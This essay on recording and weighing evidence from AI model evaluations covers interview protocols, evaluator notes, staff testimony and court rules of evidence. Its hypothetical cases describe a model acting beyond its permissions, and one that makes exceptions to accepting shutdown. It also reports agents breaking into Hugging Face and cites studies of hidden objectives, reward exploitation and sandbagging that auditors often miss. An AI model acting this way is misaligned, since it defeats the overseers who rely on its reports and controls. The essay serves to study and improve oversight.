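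A more direct check is to compare what a model says it will do with what it does. Eleos tried this with Mythos Preview, and the results support both sides of the argument about self-reports. The model reported its task preferences largely consistently, but among harmless tasks its reports only weakly predicted its choices. For example, it tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic's tests found that the model did favour complex tasks, so the result may depend on the checkpoint or the method.

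In another case, a self-report led Eleos to a behavior it could confirm. One checkpoint said, unprompted, that it was reluctant to write in the upbeat style of corporate announcements. Eleos found that the model wrote in that style without protest when instructed, but often declined if told that the user didn't care whether the work got done. It did not do this with other mundane tasks. Eleos might not have thought to run this test without the interviews.

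In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Eleos founder Robert Long argued that people who dismiss the possibility of AI welfare could exploit beings with feelings, while people who are too sympathetic could free AI systems in ways that make them harder to control. For a release decision, this suggests interviewing a model mainly to find things to test. If its answers indicate that it might ignore a restriction in some situation, evaluators should test it in that situation. They learn very little from an answer that it never would, because a safe model and an unsafe one could both give that answer.

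### A protocol for model interviews

A developer that wants to use an interview as evidence could follow these steps.

1. State the purpose, and what the developer would do differently depending on the answers. An interview about welfare needs different questions from one about how the model would act if it lost access to a file. If someone later uses a welfare interview in a release decision, they should add that to the record.

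2. Identify the checkpoint and its settings. Eleos and the psychiatrist interviewed earlier checkpoints of Mythos Preview, so their findings may not all apply to the version that Anthropic released.

3. Save everything the model received before the first question. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation), any documents, and any statement about who is asking. If there is an introduction, run some sessions without it.

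4. Write the full list of questions before the first session. The interviewer can still improvise, but should mark the questions that were not on the list.

5. Name the interviewer. For a person, give their job and any stake they have in the decision. For a model, give the version and its instructions, including any instruction to lead or challenge the other model.

6. Set the number of sessions in advance, and start each one in a new conversation. Count every session, including those that the interviewer abandoned.

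7. Repeat the questions in different words, and reverse some of them. A model that tends to agree with the questioner may say yes both when asked whether it would respect a limit and when asked whether it would sometimes break it. Report the results for each wording separately.

8. Decide how to classify the answers and choose the excerpts before reading any of them. Someone who did not conduct the interviews should do the classifying. A good rule is to print at least one excerpt from each class, with the number of sessions in that class beside it.

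9. Keep every transcript in full, with the model's visible reasoning where available, and protect it in the same way as the test logs.

Anthropic already follows several of these steps. It varies the wording, tests leading interviewers and now publishes its opening questions. A developer with less money could still do most of this by automating the sessions, as Anthropic did.

### The record in the hypothetical case

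In the hypothetical case, an employee interviewed the candidate model in 40 sessions. The memo recommending release quotes one session, in which the model responded, "I would never act outside the permissions I have been given." The filled-in record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out how the model expects to act when a task requires permission it lacks |
| Use in the decision | Quoted in the release memo; no such use planned beforehand |
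| Checkpoint | Release candidate, same settings as in the 200 test runs |
| System prompt | Standard prompt for computer tasks, saved in full; no mention of an interview |
| Questions | 10 wordings: 5 ask whether the model would stay within its permissions, 5 ask when it would go beyond them |
| Interviewer | A member of the product team, who wanted the release to go ahead |
| Sessions | 40 planned and 40 completed, 4 for each wording, each in a new conversation |
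| Classification | By a colleague from another team, who did not know which session the memo quoted |
| Rule for excerpts | None; the interviewer chose session 14 as "the clearest answer" |
| Transcripts | All 40 kept in full, closed to the product team after the last session |

The colleague sorted the answers into three classes:

| Answer | Asked whether it would stay within its permissions | Asked when it would go beyond them | All sessions |
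|---|---|---|---|
| It would always stay within them | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| It named circumstances in which it would make an exception | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| It could not predict what it would do | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The model said something similar to the quotation in only 22 of the 40 sessions, and its answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. It gave an unconditional promise in 85% of the sessions that asked whether it would stay within its permissions, but in only 25% of those that asked when it would go beyond them. The memo quotes a session from the first group. The interviewer quoted the model accurately and may have acted in good faith, but the quotation on its own sounds like a firm commitment, so executives who read the memo would have a false impression of the evidence.

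Choosing excerpts at random would help, but three randomly chosen sessions would still all have contained the unconditional promise about 16% of the time. Reporting how many sessions contained the promise would avoid the problem.

The 22 sessions measure how the model answers when asked, so it would also be a mistake to read them as a 55% chance that it will behave. The evaluators have better evidence of how it acts. They saw it take unauthorised actions in 3 of 200 runs, so the word "never" was already false, and it would still have been false if the model had made the promise in all 40 sessions.

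The 13 answers that named exceptions are probably the most useful part of the record. Suppose that in nine of them the model said it would go ahead if it believed the user had just forgotten to grant permission. The evaluators could then check whether the 3 unauthorised actions happened in that situation, and write new test tasks around it. Someone who read only the memo would not learn about this lead.

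### Unpublished and unrecorded interviews

Many of the reasons for keeping an interview private have some force, including candour. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 checkpoints whether there was anything they would be reluctant to say, one answered that it would soften criticism of Anthropic because "the audience is also the trainer." Whatever caused that answer, the conflict of interest is real, because a developer that dislikes what a model says can train it to say something else.

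Withholding the transcript from the public does not address that conflict, because the developer still has it. If the aim is candour towards the developer, an outside organisation would have to conduct the interview and keep the transcript from the staff who train the model. It could report the counts and any serious warning immediately, and release the rest after training had ended. Few organisations could do this now; Eleos, for example, had three people when Long spoke to Rodriguez.

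Published transcripts can also end up in training data. A later model could learn which answers its predecessors gave and how people reacted to them, which would make its self-reports less informative. Anthropic's suspicion about where Mythos 5.1 learned to doubt its self-reports shows that this risk is plausible. The risk is a good reason to delay publishing transcripts or to filter known ones out of training data, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of sessions or the distribution of answers, which would teach a model much less. Publishing the questions carries some of the same risk, and Anthropic seems to have decided that the benefit to readers outweighed it.

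A developer might also promise a model confidentiality to encourage frank answers. It is unclear whether anyone can owe a promise to a current AI model, but developers have a practical reason to keep one. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's trust in the company can affect what it says in a retirement interview, and future models may read about developers' broken promises. The developer should promise only what it can keep. It could tell the model that it will save the conversation but not publish it, and that reviewers or a court may read it. An unlimited promise of secrecy would be reckless if the model might reveal that it had tampered with a test.

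Some of Mythos 5.1's answers to staff included non-public information, because staff had shown it internal documents. Anthropic left those answers out of its public summary, at least partly for commercial secrecy, and called the omissions "relatively minor". That may well be true, but readers can't check it. Anthropic handled redactions better in a risk report on Mythos Preview. It made the redacted passages available to an internal review team, planned to show them to some outside reviewers, and asked these reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. It could do the same for interviews and publish the reviewers' opinion of whether the summary was fair.

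None of these reasons justifies failing to record an interview, since a developer can save a transcript and still keep it private. Anthropic rightly promises to keep transcripts of its retirement interviews without promising to publish them. But that promise applies only when a model retires. Developers should make the same commitment for earlier interviews that could affect a release decision.

The developer in the hypothetical case could reasonably leave all 40 transcripts out of its system card. But if it uses the quotation there, it should also state that it held 40 sessions and that 18 did not contain the promise.

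## Keeping evaluators' notes, staff testimony and disagreement

Even a complete set of transcripts doesn't record what the evaluators thought as they read them. An evaluator may have a hunch about an odd run, doubt that a task measures what it should, or know why the team dropped a run or gave up on a line of testing. Evaluators usually put these thoughts in notebooks, chat messages and comments on drafts, and few reach the final report.

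In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site, and left much of the analysis to other AI agents. Their report acknowledged that these agents had worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote more bluntly on social media that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anyone relying on a particular finding would want to know which outputs the researchers had found to be wrong and how they found the errors, and working notes are the natural place to record this.

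### Standards from auditing and laboratories

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow AS 1215, a documentation standard issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Their working papers must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. If they don't show that the team carried out a procedure, an oral explanation alone does not prove that it did.

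AS 1215 also requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters, along with records of disagreements within the team and how the team resolved them. The team has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final file (45 under an older version of the rule), and the firm must keep the file for seven years. After the 14 days, nobody may remove anything, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. Congress called for a seven-year rule in 2002, after Arthur Andersen shredded documents about Enron, a failing company it audited.

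The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on good laboratory practice cover daily record-keeping in more detail. They apply to safety studies, often on animals, that companies use to support applications for new drugs and other products. Scientists must record data promptly, and date and sign each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible, explain the change, and sign and date it. The same applies to electronic data. The final report must include a signed report from each scientist involved, so a pathologist who disagrees with the study director can state her own view rather than rely on the director's summary of it.

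In both fields, an inspector may ask to see the file. In-house AI evaluators mostly face no such inspection, so a developer that adopts these rules also needs someone outside the testing team to check a few files against them.

### Notes that a stranger could follow

An AI evaluator could meet most of these standards with ordinary software that timestamps each entry and keeps earlier versions. She should write entries as she works and link each one to the transcript step that prompted it. Notes that quote transcripts need the same protection as the transcripts. At METR, for instance, only the researchers involved in evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs.

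Evaluators should keep observations separate from inferences in their notes. "The model changed a file in the restricted folder at step 41" is an observation that a colleague can check, while "The model ignored the restriction" is an inference, because the model may have misunderstood the instruction. Evaluators should also write down their hunches and label them as such. If a hunch turns out to be right, a dated entry is much better evidence than someone's recollection after an accident.

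When the team excludes a run, the note should give a reason specific enough for someone outside the team to apply to the other runs. "Environment error" is too vague. Evaluators' own mistakes should be recorded in a separate log. METR keeps one for slips and near-misses in handling confidential information, and reviews them afterwards. A testing team could log and review errors such as a wrong setting or a missing file in the same way.

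An evaluator who disagrees with the conclusion should be able to sign a short dissent stating which finding she disputes, her evidence, and what would change her mind. The team leader should reply in writing, and both documents should reach the executive unedited before the decision. The reasons matter as much as the fact of disagreement. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the models this outside evaluator has tested for deceptive behaviour, records that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can see from this that there was a problem, but not whether it lay in the model, the access or the time available.

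The developer could then close the file 14 days after the decision, as auditors do, and keep it for 10 years, the period the European code sets for evaluation documents. Most of the 200 runs in the hypothetical case would need no note.

### The disputed note in the hypothetical case

In the hypothetical case, the team reports 1 unauthorised action in 198 valid runs and mentions that it excluded two runs for "environment errors". One evaluator's notes, also constructed, give a fuller account:

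| Date and type | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14 October, observation | Run 61, step 41: the model changed a file in a folder it had been told to leave alone. The test plan says the folder should be locked. It was unlocked. |
| 14 October, observation | Run ~~124~~ 142, step 18: the same thing. Just before, the model reasoned that the user had probably forgotten to grant access. (Run number corrected the same day; I had copied it wrongly.) |
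| 14 October, inference | In run 142 the model understood the restriction and went ahead. I am less sure about run 61, where its reasoning never mentions the instruction. |
| 14 October, hunch | It may treat a missing lock as permission. |
| 15 October, exclusion | The team leader excluded both runs after seeing the results. I objected in the meeting. |
| 16 October, observation | The folder was unlocked in 14 of the 200 runs. The model left it alone in the other 12, and we kept those 12 in the count. |
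| 16 October, signed dissent | Both runs should count, which gives 3 in 200. I would change my mind if the transcripts showed that the model had received permission. |
| 17 October, leader's reply | Our product always locks this folder, so these runs tell us little about the released model. |

The evaluator and her leader agree about what the model did but disagree about what the test was for. His point would be good if the developer only wanted to know about this folder, but the release limit also covers instructions that no lock enforces.

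He also excluded runs unevenly, removing the two bad runs with the fault and keeping the 12 harmless ones. The model broke the rule in 2 of the 14 runs with an unlocked folder, or 14%. The exact 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 43%, but even its lower end is above the release limit. The evaluator noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so the team should test it with new runs. An executive who had read only "1 in 198" would have no reason to ask for new runs, or to connect run 142 with the model's interview answers that it would proceed if a user had forgotten to grant permission.

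### Staff as a source

Developers also use the judgment of employees who wrote no test notes, as Anthropic did when it surveyed its staff about Claude Mythos Preview. Developers should record this evidence as testimony, along with the exact questions, how they chose whom to ask, how many people declined, and whether respondents were anonymous.

If managers follow up only with staff who gave alarming answers, the average answer will almost certainly become less alarming, even if each conversation is fair. The developer should also follow up on a sample of the reassuring answers and keep everyone's first answer alongside any revised one. It should take into account that employees may own shares in the company or worry about their jobs.

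Staff are probably more useful for what they have seen than for their estimates of overall risk. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The letter relies on *The New York Times* for this exchange. If the account is accurate, an outside evaluator would have learned more about the monitoring from a few conversations with staff than from any test score.

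### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo Research may soon hear this kind of testimony from OpenAI employees. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation (a signed statement that the information is true) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

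The rule has some advantages. Employees misremember meetings, repeat rumours and sometimes hold grudges, and a company can fairly complain if a passing remark is published as a finding. Employees may also speak more freely if the evaluator can't simply publish what they say. When OpenAI does attest to something, readers get a statement the company has to stand behind, which is worth more than an anonymous quotation.

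But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over the findings it would most like to avoid. If Apollo had heard about the two employees' warnings before anyone reported them, it would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as the messages themselves. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI has access to its internal Slack messages. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

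Asking for an attestation could also expose the employee. OpenAI might easily guess who had talked if it approved the list of interviewees and only a few people knew about the warning. Apollo could reduce this risk by requesting attestations on several questions at once.

Apollo's right to report a refusal is a valuable safeguard, but if Apollo said only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, readers would not know what. Apollo could publish how many attestations it requested and how many it received, with the general subject of each refusal. A board committee could see the remaining details. Transluce, another of the four evaluators, will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

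Evaluators sometimes withhold information themselves. METR has said it left some unflattering claims out of its pilot risk report. It also instructs staff, in its confidentiality policy, not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information. That is sensible for an organisation that depends on developers' trust, but its staff may then know of weaknesses they cannot mention. When an evaluator withholds a claim, it should at least record the claim and the reason for withholding it in its own notes.

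### OpenAI's dismissals

Staff testimony depends on employees being willing to talk. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter warning that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. Two of them tied their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

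Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had earlier asked the company to remove this access. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

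Later in October, a *Wall Street Journal* report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, said that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about its models' internal design. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice.

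On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers by 13 November. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with the four outside evaluators, including METR. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end such work. OpenAI did not end it, but all three researchers criticised the new terms, which they thought would make it easy for the company to hide things.

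The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but the researchers say it did not give its reasons in writing even to them. Some of the messages that might have cleared or incriminated them no longer exist. The dispute therefore resembles arguments over unrecorded police interviews, where each side asks outsiders to trust its memory.

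The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI was justified, because other employees can't tell what would get them fired. Wang feared that staff would be afraid to be frank with auditors, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Such rules should include an approved channel that saves every message, with access restricted so that the employee's managers can't read them. An employee accused of leaking could then show what they had sent, and the company could prove a real leak.

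### Whether lawyers make people write less

A common objection to keeping these notes is that someone may later use them in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. An evaluator who imagines a lawyer reading her hunch to a jury may tell a colleague about it instead of writing it down.

Fear of disclosure changes how people work. Before 2010, lawyers in federal civil cases could often obtain draft reports by the other side's expert witnesses. The committee that revises the federal civil rules heard that experts were working in ways meant to avoid discovery, and that some lawyers hired one set of experts to advise them and another to testify. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now protects draft expert reports and most communications between expert witnesses and the lawyers who hire them.

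That protection would rarely help an AI evaluator, because it covers experts preparing for a lawsuit rather than employees testing a product. It also does not clearly cover notes. In *Republic of Ecuador v. Hinchee* (2013), a federal appeals court ordered an expert witness to hand over his personal notes and his emails with other experts.

American government agencies have a broader protection that often lets them withhold documents in which officials give opinions before a decision, so that staff can argue frankly. This privilege generally doesn't cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it in a lawsuit if the other side's need is strong enough. It might protect a government evaluator's notes, but a private developer can't claim it.

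A developer can ask its lawyers to run a sensitive inquiry, since the law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. But the underlying facts remain open to discovery, and copying a lawyer into routine test notes doesn't make them privileged. Some courts have recognised a privilege for a company's candid criticism of itself, while others have rejected or restricted it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a shipping company's routine safety reviews. The court thought companies had enough other reasons to do them, including to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

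This reasoning seems right about whether a company will hold a safety review, but less convincing about how frankly people will write in one. So the objection has some force for hunches and early criticism, but much less for observations, exclusions and signed dissents, which the developer needs for its own decision. A developer that keeps no notes also loses its best evidence of good faith if California accuses it of making a misleading safety claim.

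A company can also keep records without handing them over. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested that allegation yet, but an evaluator who expects every note to reach a regulator quickly is probably wrong.

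Legislators could offer a narrower protection. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, and litigants generally cannot obtain those analyses. The law does not protect the patient's original medical records. A similar law for AI developers could protect hunches and inferences that evaluators send to an approved outside body, while leaving transcripts, observations and exclusion logs open to discovery. This would work only if evaluators kept the two kinds of entry separate from the start.

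## Testing what the evidence can prove

In an American jury trial, the judge first decides whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence about an AI model, which is the question of admissibility. The jury then decides how much the evidence proves, which is its weight. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern admissibility in federal courts. Many of these rules guard against mistakes that people also make outside court, such as trusting a quotation without its context, so they are a useful check on the evidence for a deployment decision.

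### The main rules

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if a danger such as misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

The party offering an item must also authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the claim. For the output of a process or system, such as a computer program, the party can describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying.

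Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury also hear any other part it should in fairness consider at the same time.

The hearsay rule generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true, as the ABA Journal's *Google Earth's digital tack, used to show location, wasn't hearsay* explains. If a bystander told a friend that a car ran a red light, the friend usually can't repeat this in court to prove that it did, because the other side could not question the bystander. One of the rule's many exceptions covers routine business records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, if the business regularly keeps such records and nothing suggests that they are untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to apply an earlier version of this exception to a train driver's account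 of a crash, because the railway had taken it mainly for use in a lawsuit.

When records are too bulky to examine in court, Rule 1006 lets a party present a summary, but that party must give the other side access to the originals.

Expert opinions face the most demanding test. Rule 702, as amended in 2023, requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Courts often judge a method using questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether anyone has tested it, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

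### Evidence from machines

Courts have usually not applied the hearsay rule to machine output. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man convicted of illegally re-entering the United States claimed that Border Patrol agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An agent had recorded the GPS coordinates of the arrest, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack at that spot, north of the border. A federal appeals court held that the tack was not hearsay, because the program had placed and labelled it automatically and only a person can make a "statement" under the rule. If someone had placed the tack and typed the label by hand, the court said, it would have been "classic hearsay".

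The ruling is a sensible reading of the rule's wording, but it leaves open whether the machine's output was correct. According to Justia's summary, the court treated malfunction and tampering as authentication issues, and the defendant had not objected to authentication at trial.

In *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth argued that a jury may depend on a machine's claim much as it depends on a witness's, and that bad design, faulty inputs or errors of analysis can make the claim misleading. Because cross-examining a machine would be pointless, she suggested other safeguards, including letting the other side test the program before trial. Becker rejects the comparison with witnesses in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a comment to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, arguing that AI outputs are neither testimony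 nor human opinion. That is true of their legal category, but a wrong output can mislead a jury however the law classifies it.

The most detailed ruling on access to a program's inner workings is the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had recovered a gun and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Some of the DNA on them was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so the state used TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a given person is to have contributed to a mixed sample. TrueAllele linked Pickett to both items, and its co-creator testified that it was reliable. His company considered the source code a trade secret and offered to let the defence inspect it only under a restrictive confidentiality agreement, with a $1 million liability for leaks. The defence objected to those terms, and the trial judge denied its request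 for access.

The appeals court reversed that decision and ordered access under a protective order, which would stop the defence's expert from passing the code to competitors. Defendants have no automatic right to access and must show a particular need. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including any support from an expert), how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The order could cover records of testing, bug reports and change logs as well as the code. The company relied on validation studies, in which people run a program on samples with known answers. Earlier courts had accepted such studies as a substitute for the code, but according to Criminal Legal News, the New Jersey judges thought those rulings had copied one another without much scrutiny. They also pointed out that outside reviewers had found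 significant errors in a breathalyser's source code.

The ruling applies only partly to language models. Reading the code that runs a model would reveal little about why it gave a particular answer, because its behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. An outsider would learn more from access to the checkpoint, its instructions and the test logs. The court's list of supporting documents applies more directly, because a change log could show whether the developer altered the model after the test.

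### Proposed Rule 707

A party that offers an AI-generated estimate of damages currently has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic in most cases, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). If an expert offered the same estimate as her own opinion, the judge would have to examine her method under Rule 702. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to machine output offered without an expert.

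The committee published a draft in August 2025 and invited comments until 16 February 2026. It received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The Justice Department argued that existing rules were enough. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice feared the draft would cover evidence that courts have long accepted, such as location data and surveillance footage. Roth supported a rule but suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

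In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule but revised the draft. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In exceptional circumstances, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

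The explanatory note to the revised draft is more useful to AI developers than the rule. It suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. Good validation studies can overcome this problem, and language models would often need them.

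The rule's prospects are poor. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years. Specialists who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Ontario may act sooner. Its civil rules committee has proposed requiring parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts they used, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

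### The rules applied to a model's promise

Suppose the release memo in the hypothetical case also contains this sentence: "In a private interview, the model said it would accept shutdown." The developer offers it as evidence that the model will stop when told to. The interview log, also hypothetical, shows that the interview was conducted on an earlier checkpoint, three weeks before the 200 test runs. The interviewer asked whether the model would accept being shut down if its developers had a good reason. The model answered that it would, once it had finished any task that might cause harm if interrupted.

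**Relevance.** The answer proves that the model can produce a reassuring sentence, but it is relevant to whether the model will stop only if models that give this answer stop more or less often than models that don't. If training has taught every model to give it, the answer doesn't change the probability that the model will stop, so it fails even Rule 401's low standard for relevance.

**Authentication.** The log can show that the words came from the earlier checkpoint, but not that the release candidate would answer the same way, so the memo's reference to "the model" is misleading. The simplest remedy would be to repeat the interview on the release candidate.

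The memo is incomplete because it leaves out the condition in the question and the exception in the answer. The exception matters more, because a model that carries on to finish its task has not stopped when told to. An opponent in court could insist that the jury hear the full exchange.

**Hearsay.** On the reasoning of the Google Earth case, the model's words are probably not hearsay, since no person made the assertion. The memo is different, because a person wrote it to report what the model said. The business records exception might not help the developer, since the interviewer wrote the memo to support one release and not as a routine record. A transcript that the software saved automatically would avoid the problem. (Someone suing the developer could probably use the memo anyway, because a company generally can't object on hearsay grounds when an opponent quotes what its employees said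 about their work.)

A claim that the model accepted shutdown "in most interviews" would be a summary of many records, so the developer would have to let the other side examine all the transcripts, including those in which the model refused.

Predicting what a model will do from what it said takes specialised knowledge, so a court would probably expect an expert to justify the prediction. She would have to explain her method and say how often it is wrong, which here means how often models that promised to accept shutdown later resisted it in a test. The memo doesn't include that figure, and the developer has never measured it.

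### What a known error rate would add

To measure an error rate, a developer needs models whose faults it already knows. It could train 10 models to resist shutdown in certain situations, leave 10 others sound, and have interviewers question all 20 without knowing which were which. In this hypothetical example, the interviewers flag 8 of the 10 faulty models and 2 of the 10 sound ones.

An 80% detection rate sounds impressive, but the meaning of a flag also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose that 5% of models have it. Among 1,000 models, the expected results would be:

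| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged models are faulty, so a flag raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 17%. Of the 770 models with a clean interview, 10 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. Most flags are false alarms because sound models far outnumber faulty ones.

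Both figures depend on the assumption that 5% of models have the fault. If 30% had it, a flagged model would have a 63% chance of having the fault, and a model with a clean interview would still have a nearly 10% chance. Nobody knows the real proportion for a fault such as hidden resistance to shutdown, so a developer should report its results for several plausible values.

The validation study also covered only 20 models. The exact 95% interval is about 44% to 97% for the 8 in 10 rate, and about 3% to 56% for the 2 in 10 rate. If the true rates were 44% and 56%, the interview would flag sound models more often than faulty ones, and a flag would slightly lower the chance of a fault, to 4%. If they were 97% and 3%, a flag would raise it to about 67%. Both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes, but the study is clearly too small to establish that a flagged model has a 17% chance of a fault.

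These calculations also assume that the candidate resembles the models in the study. A fault that a developer plants may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, or harder if the developer also trained the model to hide it.

### Detection rates in real experiments

Researchers have tested auditors on models with planted faults, though the auditors could usually do more than interview the models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Anthropic and outside collaborators trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not find it.

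One failure is a reason for caution about conversation as a method, though it is too little evidence to estimate a detection rate. Access to training data helped the successful teams a great deal, and outside evaluators rarely get it.

Automated auditors did worse on the same model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) reports that an AI agent working alone identified the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, given a description of the behaviour to measure, built tests that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of cases. Confirming a specific suspicion is evidently easier than searching for an unknown fault.

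A clean result is almost worthless when the auditor's detection rate is low. Even if the auditor never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 5% to 4.4% at a detection rate of 13%, and to 3.0% at a rate of 42%. These figures are illustrations, since both detection rates come from a single planted objective and newer auditors may be better. An auditor might also notice that something is wrong without identifying the cause.

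False alarms are harder to find in the published results, because many studies focus on whether auditors catch the faulty models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 study by AISI and others, is an exception. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test of ability) under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Further training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an evaluator who took any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly flagged some models that were not sandbagging.

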